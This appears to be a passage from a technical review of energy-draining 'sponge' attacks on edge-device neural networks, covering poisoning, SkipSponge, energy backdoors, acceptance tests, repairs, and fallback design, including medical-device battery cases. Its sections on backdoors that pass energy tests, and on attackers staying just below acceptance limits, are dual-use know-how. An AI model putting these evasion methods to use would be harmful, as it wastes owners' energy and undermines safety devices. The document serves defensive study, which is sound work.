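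Cleaning can use more energy than it saves, because it can damage images and make them harder to classify. In *GateDrain*, some cleaning settings lowered accuracy on normal images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. The best setting lowered the share of attacked images sent to the cloud by 14.3 points. If that setting also raised the share of normal images sent by 7.5 points, it would reduce total transmissions only if more than a third of all images were under attack and the attacker had not prepared for the cleaning.

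Even if the device ran the purifier only after an alarm, purifying each attacked input would drain the battery faster than the attack does. Purification uses ten times the energy of a normal inference, while the strongest attack on the gesture network adds only 1.6 times that of a normal inference. A mains-powered server could run the purifier instead, but the device would then use energy to send it the images.

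## Finding and repairing wasteful models before deployment

Cleaning the input does not help against a persistent attack, because the model itself wastes energy on ordinary inputs. Monitoring can also miss the waste, because the device's first baseline already includes it. The owner's best chance to find the problem is before installation, when a mains-powered computer can run the model on thousands of inputs.

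### How much energy tampered models waste

Sponge poisoning requires control over part of the training. The attacker changes the training objective to reward non-zero activations as well as correct answers, so that a zero-skipping chip has less to skip. Cinà and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the updates during training, and found that raising this to 15 per cent made almost no difference. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16, a larger classifier, on three image collections: CIFAR-10, German road signs and celebrity faces. At the attack's stronger settings, simulated energy use rose by 22 to 57 per cent. On the faces, the poisoned networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones.

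Two other groups repeated the attack and got very different results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues had measured an increase of 22 to 23 per cent. te Lintelo and colleagues found 22.6 per cent, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found only 0.6 per cent, and no more than 2.4 per cent on any network.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the clean networks. A network's energy ratio is its energy use with zero-skipping divided by its energy use without it. Cinà and colleagues' clean network had a ratio of 0.75, so an attack could increase its energy use by at most 34 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the re-test's clean network, which had a ratio of 0.87. The re-test may also have used a weaker form of the attack, since ResNet-18's accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. All these figures come from simulations, and the phone measurements described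 earlier are not conclusive.

Te Lintelo and colleagues developed SkipSponge, an attack that requires no access to the training process. It alters a finished model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, so that ReLU sets fewer values to zero. The attacker needs the weights and at most 1 per cent of the training data. On one network, five images were enough to raise energy use by 3.3 per cent.

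Across the networks tested, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent. The largest increase was on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. On seven of the eight image classifiers, accuracy fell by the full five percentage points that the researchers allowed. For ResNet-18 on the Tiny ImageNet collection, the attack lowered accuracy from 57 to 52 per cent and raised energy use by only 1.4 per cent. Sponge poisoning raised the same network's energy use by 24.8 per cent and lowered its accuracy by three points. SkipSponge is easier to carry out than sponge poisoning, but on image classifiers it usually wastes less energy and is easier to notice.

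### Comparing a new model with a trusted one

A company that outsources training normally checks the finished model's accuracy on images the contractor has never had. An acceptance test can use the same images to measure energy per inference and the activation density of each layer. The company then compares these values with those of a trusted reference model, such as the previous version.

The test does not need many images. Suppose energy use has a standard deviation of 5 per cent across images. With 400 images per model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.35 per cent, and even SkipSponge's smallest effect, 1.4 per cent, would be four times that. Running both models on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise.

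The density of each layer, meaning its share of non-zero activations, can show where the extra work comes from. In VGG-16, te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised density in every layer, to more than 99 per cent in some layers. A ReLU layer that almost never outputs a zero is suspicious even without a clean model for comparison. SkipSponge left density unchanged in some layers and raised it by only a few percentage points in others, and te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that a victim could not easily spot the attack.

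That conclusion holds for an owner who has only the altered model. An owner who also has the original would find a difference of a few points after comparing the two on a few hundred images. The comparison should give most weight to the first layers, which have the most activations and accounted for most of SkipSponge's extra energy use.

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one, comparing checksums is an even simpler test. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file. In one SkipSponge scenario, an attacker downloads a well-known model, alters it and uploads it again. The altered file's checksum would differ from the original publisher's, so the change could be detected without running the model. This test doesn't work for a newly trained model, because there is no original to compare it with.

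### When there is no reference

A company that outsources training may never have had a clean version of the model. Training one in-house would cost as much as the work it outsourced, and hiring a second contractor to train another copy would double the price.

Without a reference, the owner has to estimate how much energy a clean model should use, which is difficult. The energy ratios of Cinà and colleagues' six clean networks ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, depending on the architecture and the images. Even the two clean ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 mentioned above, which share an architecture, have energy ratios that differ by 16 per cent, far more than SkipSponge adds to most classifiers.

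An attacker who knows the limit can also stay below it. Suppose the buyer of a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 accepts any energy ratio up to 0.85. Cinà and colleagues' stronger attack produced a ratio of 0.89, so the buyer would reject that model. Their weaker attack produced a ratio of 0.82, so that model would pass, although it uses 19 per cent more energy than the clean network.

Even a loose limit restricts the damage. If the buyer set it at 0.77, the highest of the six clean values, an attacker could raise the ratio of the network with the lowest clean value by at most 22 per cent, instead of the 57 per cent that the attack achieved without a limit. The owner should also plan the battery life around the energy measured in the test, so that the device lasts as long as planned, even if it would have lasted longer with a clean model.

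### Backdoors that pass the test

An energy backdoor makes a model use extra energy only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The owner's test images don't contain the trigger, so measuring energy use on them shows only the model's normal behaviour. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible because even a patch of three by three colour pixels has more than 10⁶⁵ possible versions, not counting where it could be placed in the image.

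Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built such a backdoor for zero-skipping chips in 2025, assuming the attacker fully controls training. The table gives the simulated energy per inference in millijoules.

| Network and images | Clean model | Backdoored model, ordinary images | Backdoored model, images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.57 | 50.39 | 50.98 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 51.46 | 52.15 |
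| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 82.23 | 82.81 | 83.96 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 83.96 | 84.89 |

The first model would pass any energy test on ordinary images, since it uses slightly less energy on them than the clean model does. The other three use 0.7 to 2.0 per cent more, which a comparison with a good reference might reveal. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoor also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by three to five percentage points. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain that saving energy on ordinary images conflicts with wasting it on triggered ones, and a small network may not have the capacity to learn both.

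This backdoor is hard to find but does little harm. The trigger raises the backdoored model's energy use by only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent, and it has to appear in most inputs to have even that effect on the battery.

Backdoors in networks with early exits could waste much more, because a triggered image may have to pass through every block. *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, 2023) describes a backdoor that slows down such networks on triggered inputs but barely changes the work needed for ordinary ones. The attacker needs to poison only a small part of the training data.

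Some triggers can also occur naturally. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey describes a backdoor in multi-exit networks that responds to simulated rain. An outdoor camera running such a model might pass a test on dry images and then waste energy whenever it rained, with no attacker nearby. The owner can reduce this risk by testing the model in all the weather and lighting the device is likely to encounter. A cap on the model's work is more reliable against triggers that nobody would include in a test by chance, because it applies to poisoned and clean models alike.

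### Repair by further training

An owner who finds a wasteful model can try to train it back to normal. Cinà and colleagues did this by reversing the reward for non-zero activations. The repair minimises

classification error + λ × Σ a²/(a² + σ),

where a is an activation, the sum runs over all activations in the network, and λ sets how much saving energy matters compared with accuracy. The fraction is a smooth way of counting non-zero values. With σ at 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and one of 0.001 as 0.01. Training can gradually reduce this sum, whereas an exact count would jump between whole numbers and give the training no direction to follow.

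Cinà and colleagues applied the repair to the most wasteful version of each network.

| Network and images | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy ratio, repaired | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
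| VGG-16, road signs | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, faces | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
| VGG-16, faces | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair removed 88 per cent of the extra energy use. On the road signs, it removed 55 per cent for ResNet-18 and only 18 per cent for VGG-16, which also lost almost three points of accuracy. The repaired face networks were more accurate than the clean ones and used 11 to 16 per cent less energy. The same penalty might therefore be worth using in ordinary training, though Cinà and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can leave parts of the network permanently inactive.

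The repair took 100 passes through the training data, as many as the original training. With far fewer passes, the model used more energy or was less accurate than a clean one. Cinà and colleagues conclude that it makes more sense to throw a poisoned model away, particularly for owners who outsourced the training because they lacked computing power.

Whether the repair saves more energy than it uses depends on how many devices will run the model. Training on one image takes about three times as much computation as one inference, so 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are equivalent to about 15 million inferences. For ResNet-18, the repair cuts energy per inference by 16 per cent. If the training computer were as efficient as the device, a single device running one inference a second would need almost three years to save as much energy as the repair used, while a thousand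 devices would need about a day. The repair also uses mains electricity, which is much cheaper than replacing batteries in the field.

However, the repair counts activations only on the owner's training images, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in those images.

### Noise, clipping and fine-pruning

te Lintelo and colleagues tested cheaper repairs on both SkipSponge and sponge poisoning. They added random noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, or clipped the weights to a narrower range, until the model lost five points of accuracy. Neither method had much effect on most models, and clipping sometimes increased the energy use. In VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, it raised SkipSponge's effect from 11.8 to 12.9 per cent.

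They then adapted the repairs to how SkipSponge works. The adapted noise only lowers the biases in front of the ReLU layers, and the adapted clipping limits the positive ones. In adapted fine-pruning, the owner sets some positive biases to zero and then trains the model for 5 per cent of the original number of passes. The table shows how much more energy each model used than a clean one, before and after repair.

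| Attack, network and images | Before repair | Noise on weights | Adapted noise | Adapted clipping | Adapted fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipSponge, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% | −0.1% | 0.8% |
| SkipSponge, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| SkipSponge, VGG-16, road signs | 6.5% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| SkipSponge, autoencoder, digits | 13.1% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
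| Sponge poisoning, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Sponge poisoning, VGG-16, road signs | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

The adapted repairs work best where SkipSponge increased energy use the least. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning is the most attractive repair because it also raised accuracy from 87 to 91 per cent, one point below the clean model. Noise and clipping can reduce accuracy by up to five points beyond the loss caused by the attack. On a network that edits photographs of faces, fine-pruning removed about three-quarters of the extra energy use but left the pictures visibly blurred and oversaturated.

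Almost none of the repairs in this group helped against sponge poisoning of image classifiers. That attack changes parameters throughout the network, so correcting the biases leaves most of the damage in place. Fine-pruning the poisoned road-sign network saved no energy and lowered its accuracy from 74 to 51 per cent. Te Lintelo and colleagues also tried short retraining with a penalty on large parameters, which could remove the extra energy use, but only by making the model less accurate.

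An owner who doesn't know which attack changed the model therefore cannot rely on a quick repair. Fine-pruning is worth trying, but the owner should then repeat the acceptance test and replace the model if it still uses too much energy.

### Pruning models for wearable sensors

Pruning is popular on small devices because it makes models smaller. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* proposes it as a defence against sponge attacks on networks that recognise activities from motion-sensor recordings. The researchers used two public smartphone datasets, UCI HAR and MotionSense. They poisoned 10 or 100 per cent of the training data, then removed 10 to 50 per cent of the trained network's weights or of its neurons, the units that make up each layer.

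The paper reports that removing 10 per cent of the neurons clearly lowered energy use and response time while keeping accuracy similar. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when it removed whole neurons. Removing individual weights gave better results overall.

The energy measurements are too weak to support much of this. The researchers ran the networks on a Windows desktop with a powerful graphics card and estimated energy use with the CodeCarbon software package. Some readings were zero, which they attribute to CodeCarbon's limited precision. The energy differences were slight, and the clean model's starting value varied between runs. Ordinary graphics-card software generally does not skip calculations involving zeros, as Gu and colleagues also note, so it is unclear why a poisoned network of the same size should have used more energy on this computer.

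A later survey reports that pruning reduced the attack's effect from a factor of about 4 to 1.3. Neither figure appears in the original paper's text, and a ratio calculated from its graphs would be unreliable when some plotted values are zero.

Pruning can also save energy without undoing the attack. Suppose a chip skips any multiplication by zero, and a clean network has an activation density of 0.6 and a poisoned one 0.9. The poisoned network does 1.5 times as many multiplications. If pruning sets 30 per cent of the weights to zero in both, the clean network does 42 per cent of all possible multiplications and the poisoned one 63 per cent, which is still 1.5 times as many. The owner of the poisoned network gets roughly the battery life of an unpruned clean one, and may wrongly conclude that pruning has repaired it. A fair test compares the pruned model with a clean model pruned by the same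 amount, on the chip that will run it.

### Training a clean model to resist hostile inputs

Before deployment, the owner can also prepare a clean model for attacks on its inputs. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, paired with the correct outputs, to the training data. This can teach an object detector not to report false objects in the background, so later stages have fewer boxes to process. Researchers reported in 2025 that adversarial training raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on edge hardware.

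The method has been less successful for networks on zero-skipping chips. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, Krithivasan and colleagues tried adversarial training, activation thresholds and compression in 2020, but none of these defenses substantially reduced the attacks' effect without making the model less accurate. Müller and Quiring tried further training on flat photographs, which also had only a small effect.

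Adversarial training can also be very slow if each attacked input takes long to compute. At 4.6 seconds per recording, running the per-input attack once on all 60,000 training recordings of handwritten digits would take more than three days, and the attacks would need updating as the network changed. Universal masks are much quicker to compute, so training against many different ones would be feasible, though Raptis and Stratigopoulos did not test this.

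They suggest penalising high spike rates during training instead, by adding the number of spikes, multiplied by a constant, to the error that training minimises.

This should lower normal energy use but does not limit the worst case, because training reduces only the average over the training recordings. Suppose a penalty reduces the gesture network's normal 381 million synaptic operations per recording by 30 per cent, to 267 million, but the per-input attack can still reach 942 million. The battery lasts longer in normal use, but the energy inflation rises from about 2.5 to 3.5. If the owner used the savings to fit a smaller battery, an attack would empty it sooner than before.

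## What the device does after an alarm or a spent budget

An alarm saves no energy until the device changes what it does. The fallback is what the device does instead of a normal inference once a defence has intervened, such as skipping the input or going to sleep. Every fallback has a drawback for the user, so an attacker who can set off the alarm may not need to drain the battery to do harm. In an extreme case described in the survey by Gu and colleagues, researchers used batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds to defend a pipeline of several models against an attack called AESOP. The pipeline either slowed drastically or discarded 96.7 per cent of its data.

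Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attackers who trigger a fallback on purpose. Their target was a system that answers only if it can prove that no small change to the input would alter the answer. By poisoning 1 per cent of the training data, they reduced the share of provable answers by up to 95 percentage points on inputs that contained their trigger. If a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback, the system's average usefulness is

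(1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback.

Suppose the main model is right 90 per cent of the time and the fallback 60 per cent. If the fallback handles 1 per cent of inputs, the system is right 89.7 per cent of the time, and the fallback's weakness hardly matters. If it handles 95 per cent, the system is right 61.5 per cent of the time. An owner should therefore judge a fallback by how well the device would perform using the fallback alone.

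### Six responses

| Response | Energy saved | Function lost | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the input | whatever part of the inference has not yet run | one answer | make the important inputs expensive |
| Sample less often | proportional to the cut in rate | events between samples | set off the alarm before a brief event |
| Use a smaller model with a fixed cost | the difference between the models | accuracy on hard inputs | force the switch, then fool the weaker model |
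| Send the input elsewhere | local computation, minus radio energy | answers when there is no connection | make the device send everything |
| Sleep | nearly all | everything until it wakes | set off the alarm, then act unobserved |
| Alert a person | none until the person acts | none at first | cause false alarms until people ignore them |

Sampling less often is the easiest response to scale to the size of the drain. The gesture network from the earlier examples normally uses 8.98 millijoules a second. Under the universal mask, it could stay at that rate by running every 1.09 seconds instead of every second, which would give 8 per cent fewer answers. Under the per-input attack, it would have to run about every 2.5 seconds, which would give 60 per cent fewer.

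A smaller model helps only if the network uses most of the energy. In *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (2025), inference used 83 to 91 per cent of the energy in image classification. With an audio model, converting the sound into a suitable form used about 88 per cent and inference less than 2.5 per cent, so a smaller network would save almost no energy.

Sleep saves the most energy if the attacker can't wake the device. *An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node* (2026) describes a camera that draws 60 microamps while it waits for motion. Each wake-up takes 452 milliseconds and uses 28.7 millijoules, as much as two minutes of standby. The battery lasts 90 days at an average of 3.07 joules an hour, or about 80 wake-ups an hour. If an attacker kept triggering the motion sensor so that the camera never returned to standby, the battery would last about 29 hours. A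 sleeping device therefore has to ignore its motion sensor for a while or limit how often the sensor can wake it.

Whether a device should sleep after an alarm depends more on its purpose than on its hardware. If a camera that counts wildlife sleeps for a night, it leaves a gap in the data, which its owner can usually accept. *Terracorder* (2024), a wildlife-monitoring device, draws 0.097 milliamps in deep sleep and 49.33 when it activates its camera, so sleeping makes the battery last far longer. *ZoionNET* (2026) detects intruding animals by sound and warns people by text message. If a false alarm about an energy attack put that device to sleep, an animal could arrive without anyone being warned.

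### Medical devices that cannot sleep

A wearable heart monitor can't sleep either, because a dangerous rhythm may start at any time. The documented cases below show what can happen when such a device runs low on power or reaches a limit meant to save energy. None involved an attack on an AI model.

The Zio AT is a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and transmits suspicious events for review. To save battery power for 14 days of monitoring, it transmits at most 100 events that the patient marks and 500 that it detects itself, according to iRhythm's *Zio AT Clinical Reference Manual*. In a warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that patients reached the limit more often than expected and received no notice when transmission stopped. Complaints about the limit included two deaths and significant arrhythmias that physicians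 did not hear about. An FDA inspection record describes a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of a fast, dangerous rhythm. The report of this episode arrived a week later, and the company found that the patch had used up its transmissions.

iRhythm replied that it told healthcare providers when a patient approached the limit and offered a replacement patch. The FDA considered this inadequate because physicians need to understand the limit before a patient reaches it. iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* states both limits. In October 2024 the company received a first clearance for updates to the device, as Medical Device Network reported in *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*. A safer budget would reserve some transmissions for the most dangerous rhythms and warn the physician well before the rest ran out.

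*Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes implanted defibrillators that accepted an unlimited number of radio wake-up commands. A nearby attacker could have shortened the battery's life by repeating the command. The manufacturer fixed newer models with a software update. On older ones, a doctor could only switch the radio off permanently, which would also end remote monitoring. The advisory recommends against this for most patients because home monitoring improves survival. It reports no known public exploits. A 2017 notice, which BioSpace published as *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears*, also listed rapid battery depletion as a possible harm and reported no known injuries.

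An alert to a person works only if it leaves enough time to act. The FDA (2016) warned of a battery fault in implanted defibrillators. These devices normally alerted patients three months before they needed a replacement, but some of the faulty batteries ran out within 24 hours of the alert.

A remote sensor should base its low-battery alert on the time remaining at the current rate of use, not on a fixed charge. Suppose the owner needs two weeks to reach a device that runs only the gesture network on a 36,000-joule battery. At the normal rate of 776 joules a day, an alert at 30 per cent charge is early enough. Under the per-input attack, which uses 1,920 joules a day, the alert has to come at 75 per cent.

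### The radio energy of sending work elsewhere

The device can offload an input to a server instead of, or in addition to, processing it locally, but the radio also uses energy. The survey *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) describes offloading as worthwhile mainly when the device has enough energy and a stable connection, and as particularly suitable for wearables that can pass work to a nearby phone.

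A device's energy use can depend heavily on how much data it sends. *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) measured a swallowable sensor that used 0.091 microamp-hours a minute when it classified its own readings and then went into standby, but 5.14 when it sent the raw readings over Bluetooth. Nine local classifications and one transmission used 5.96 microamp-hours in total, while ten transmissions used 51.35, so an attacker who made such a device send every reading instead of every tenth would multiply its energy use by 8.6.

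Sending only a result can take very little energy. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) estimates 7 microjoules for transmitting a list of detected objects over Wi-Fi, about 1/31,700 of the energy of one inference. That estimate multiplies an assumed power by tens of microseconds of sending time, so it leaves out the energy for keeping the connection open. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) includes this energy when it compares the two methods for heart-monitoring patches. A patch that classifies locally can leave its radio off until it detects an anomaly, so an input that causes false detections would also switch the radio on.

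### GateDrain: a fallback that overloads the cloud

The devices that Gu and colleagues studied in *GateDrain* send uncertain images to the cloud as part of normal operation, and the attack raises the share of images they send from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. An image is uncertain if the probabilities of its two most likely classes differ by less than 0.72, so the attack narrows that gap.

The attacks also worked well when the attacker lacked the network's weights or the time to compute a new disturbance for each image. An attack prepared on a different network raised the share to 69.4 per cent, and one fixed disturbance raised it to 78.75 per cent. Random trials in which the attacker observed only where each image went raised it to 88.5 per cent.

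The device runs its own network on every image, so its average energy per image is E_local + q × E_radio, where q is the share of images it sends. The attack raises this total by 37 per cent if sending an image takes as much energy as classifying it on the device, and by 95 per cent if sending takes ten times as much. The paper does not report radio energy, so the increase for this system is unknown.

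Sending more images to the cloud can also delay responses for other users, because their images wait in the same queue. In the simulation, all users together submitted 50 images a second, and the cloud processor needed 27.4 milliseconds per image, so it could handle 36.5 a second. Normally about 23 a second reached it. When attackers controlled half of the images and made the device send all of the attackers' images to the cloud, the number rose to 36.5, the processor's full capacity. Images then queued whenever several arrived close together. The 99th percentile of response time for legitimate users, which only the slowest 1 per cent of responses exceed, rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, although the total number of images submitted had not increased.

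The size of this effect depends on spare capacity. At 30 images a second, the attack multiplied the 99th percentile by only 1.6. With other arrival patterns at 50 a second, the factor ranged from 2.3 to 12.8. The simulation used processing times measured on real hardware but left out network delays.

Gu and colleagues' defence, Bounded Escalation, uses the individual and common allowances discussed under energy budgets and also gives authenticated users priority. It admits unauthenticated users only while fewer than 32 of the queue's 64 places are full. The table shows the results with and without the common allowance when 25 attackers each used ten false identities. The times exclude refused requests.

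| Defence | 99th percentile, authenticated users | 99th percentile, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, no common allowance | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, common allowance | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The common allowance accounts for nearly all of the improvement for legitimate users as a whole. In a shorter test with that allowance alone, the wait was 94 milliseconds and the device refused 51.9 per cent of requests. The rest of the defence matters when the owner sets a looser allowance. At 32 requests a second, authenticated users waited up to 1,623 milliseconds at the 99th percentile with the allowance alone, and 76 milliseconds with the full defence.

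Users whose requests are refused receive the device's own answer. This is a reasonable fallback for an unaltered image but a poor one for an attacked image, because the attack reduced the local network's accuracy from 73.1 to 28.8 per cent. Refusing a request after the device has sent the image also saves no radio energy. To protect its battery, the device would have to limit its own sending or ask for permission with a short message before sending the image.

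### Choosing tasks when energy is short

Some sensors have no battery and instead store energy from light or radio waves in small capacitors. An attacker can stop them by blocking the source, for example by covering a solar panel. *Application-aware Energy Attack Mitigation in the Battery-less Internet of Things* (Singhal, Voigt and Mottola, 2023) presents EAM, a system that decides which tasks such a device should still run.

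EAM relies on a separate detector to report whether an attack is under way and how long it will last. It uses this report to select one of five profiles: normal, low power, critical, short attack or long attack. The programmer specifies in advance which tasks each profile runs and how often. EAM also directs incoming energy to the capacitors that supply the tasks due next. For example, a ventilation controller could keep measuring temperature during an attack but postpone moving a vent, which uses more energy.

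Singhal and colleagues tested EAM in simulations with recorded solar power, which they set to zero during attacks. With EAM, the device completed 23.3 per cent more full cycles, from sensing to action, than with two existing methods. EAM also did better without an attack, so the device could have entered the attack with more stored energy. When the device started with equal energy under all methods, it still completed up to twice as many cycles with EAM. Running EAM once takes less than 2 nanojoules, compared with 16 to 93 microjoules for each of the device's tasks.

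The tests assumed the detector was right, so they do not measure the harm false alarms would cause. Later schedulers for battery-less devices, such as those in *Optimal energy-aware task scheduling for batteryless IoT devices* (2024) and *MDP-based Energy-aware Task Scheduling for Battery-less IoT* (2025), handle ordinary energy shortages, not attacks.

A battery-powered device could use the same profiles and minimum task rates. However, EAM starts a task if the capacitor holds the energy the task normally needs, and a sponge attack makes the task use more. Like a shared energy budget, the scheduler would therefore need a cap on each task's work. Unlike a capacitor, a battery without a charger does not refill when the attack ends, so the device may still have to run fewer tasks afterward.

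### Returning to normal

A fixed period of sleep after each alarm lets an attacker easily disable the device. Suppose the gesture sensor uses the cumulative-sum test from the earlier example, which detects the universal mask after an average of 146 seconds, and then sleeps for an hour. An attacker who applies the mask each time the sensor wakes up can keep it asleep 96 per cent of the time, while using the mask for less than 4 per cent of the time. Without any defence, the mask would shorten the battery's life by only 8 per cent. Doubling the sleep period after every alarm would make the attack even easier.

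A guaranteed minimum rate avoids this. If the minimum is one inference a minute, even the per-input attack can use only 32 joules a day at that rate, about 4 per cent of the sensor's normal consumption. These inferences should again come at unpredictable times. They also let the device measure whether the attack is continuing, which it cannot do while fully asleep. Confirming that a drain as small as the mask's has ended may take around 100 readings, or an hour and 40 minutes at this rate.

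Using the same threshold to enter and leave the fallback causes rapid switching when energy use stays close to it. EAM has this weakness because it switches between its normal and low-power profiles at a single level of stored energy, and Singhal and colleagues describe no minimum time in either profile. Switching can also use a lot of energy. In *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, preparing the model accounted for around 9 to 16 per cent of the energy of a classification. A device that reloaded a model for every input could therefore lose more energy than the universal mask adds.

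Engineers usually prevent such switching with two thresholds. The gesture sensor could enter its fallback when the average of 100 readings rises above 9.5 millijoules and leave when it falls below 9.2, staying in its current mode between these values. The energy budget should carry over when the mode changes, because an attacker could otherwise get a fresh allowance by causing a switch. Gu and colleagues tested Bounded Escalation, whose allowances run continuously, against attackers who switched on and off every few seconds. The 99th-percentile time for authenticated users stayed at 72 to 73 milliseconds.

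Waiting doesn't repair a poisoned model, so it needs a different recovery rule. If the main model still uses too much energy on stored reference inputs, the device should keep running a trusted smaller model until the owner replaces the main one.
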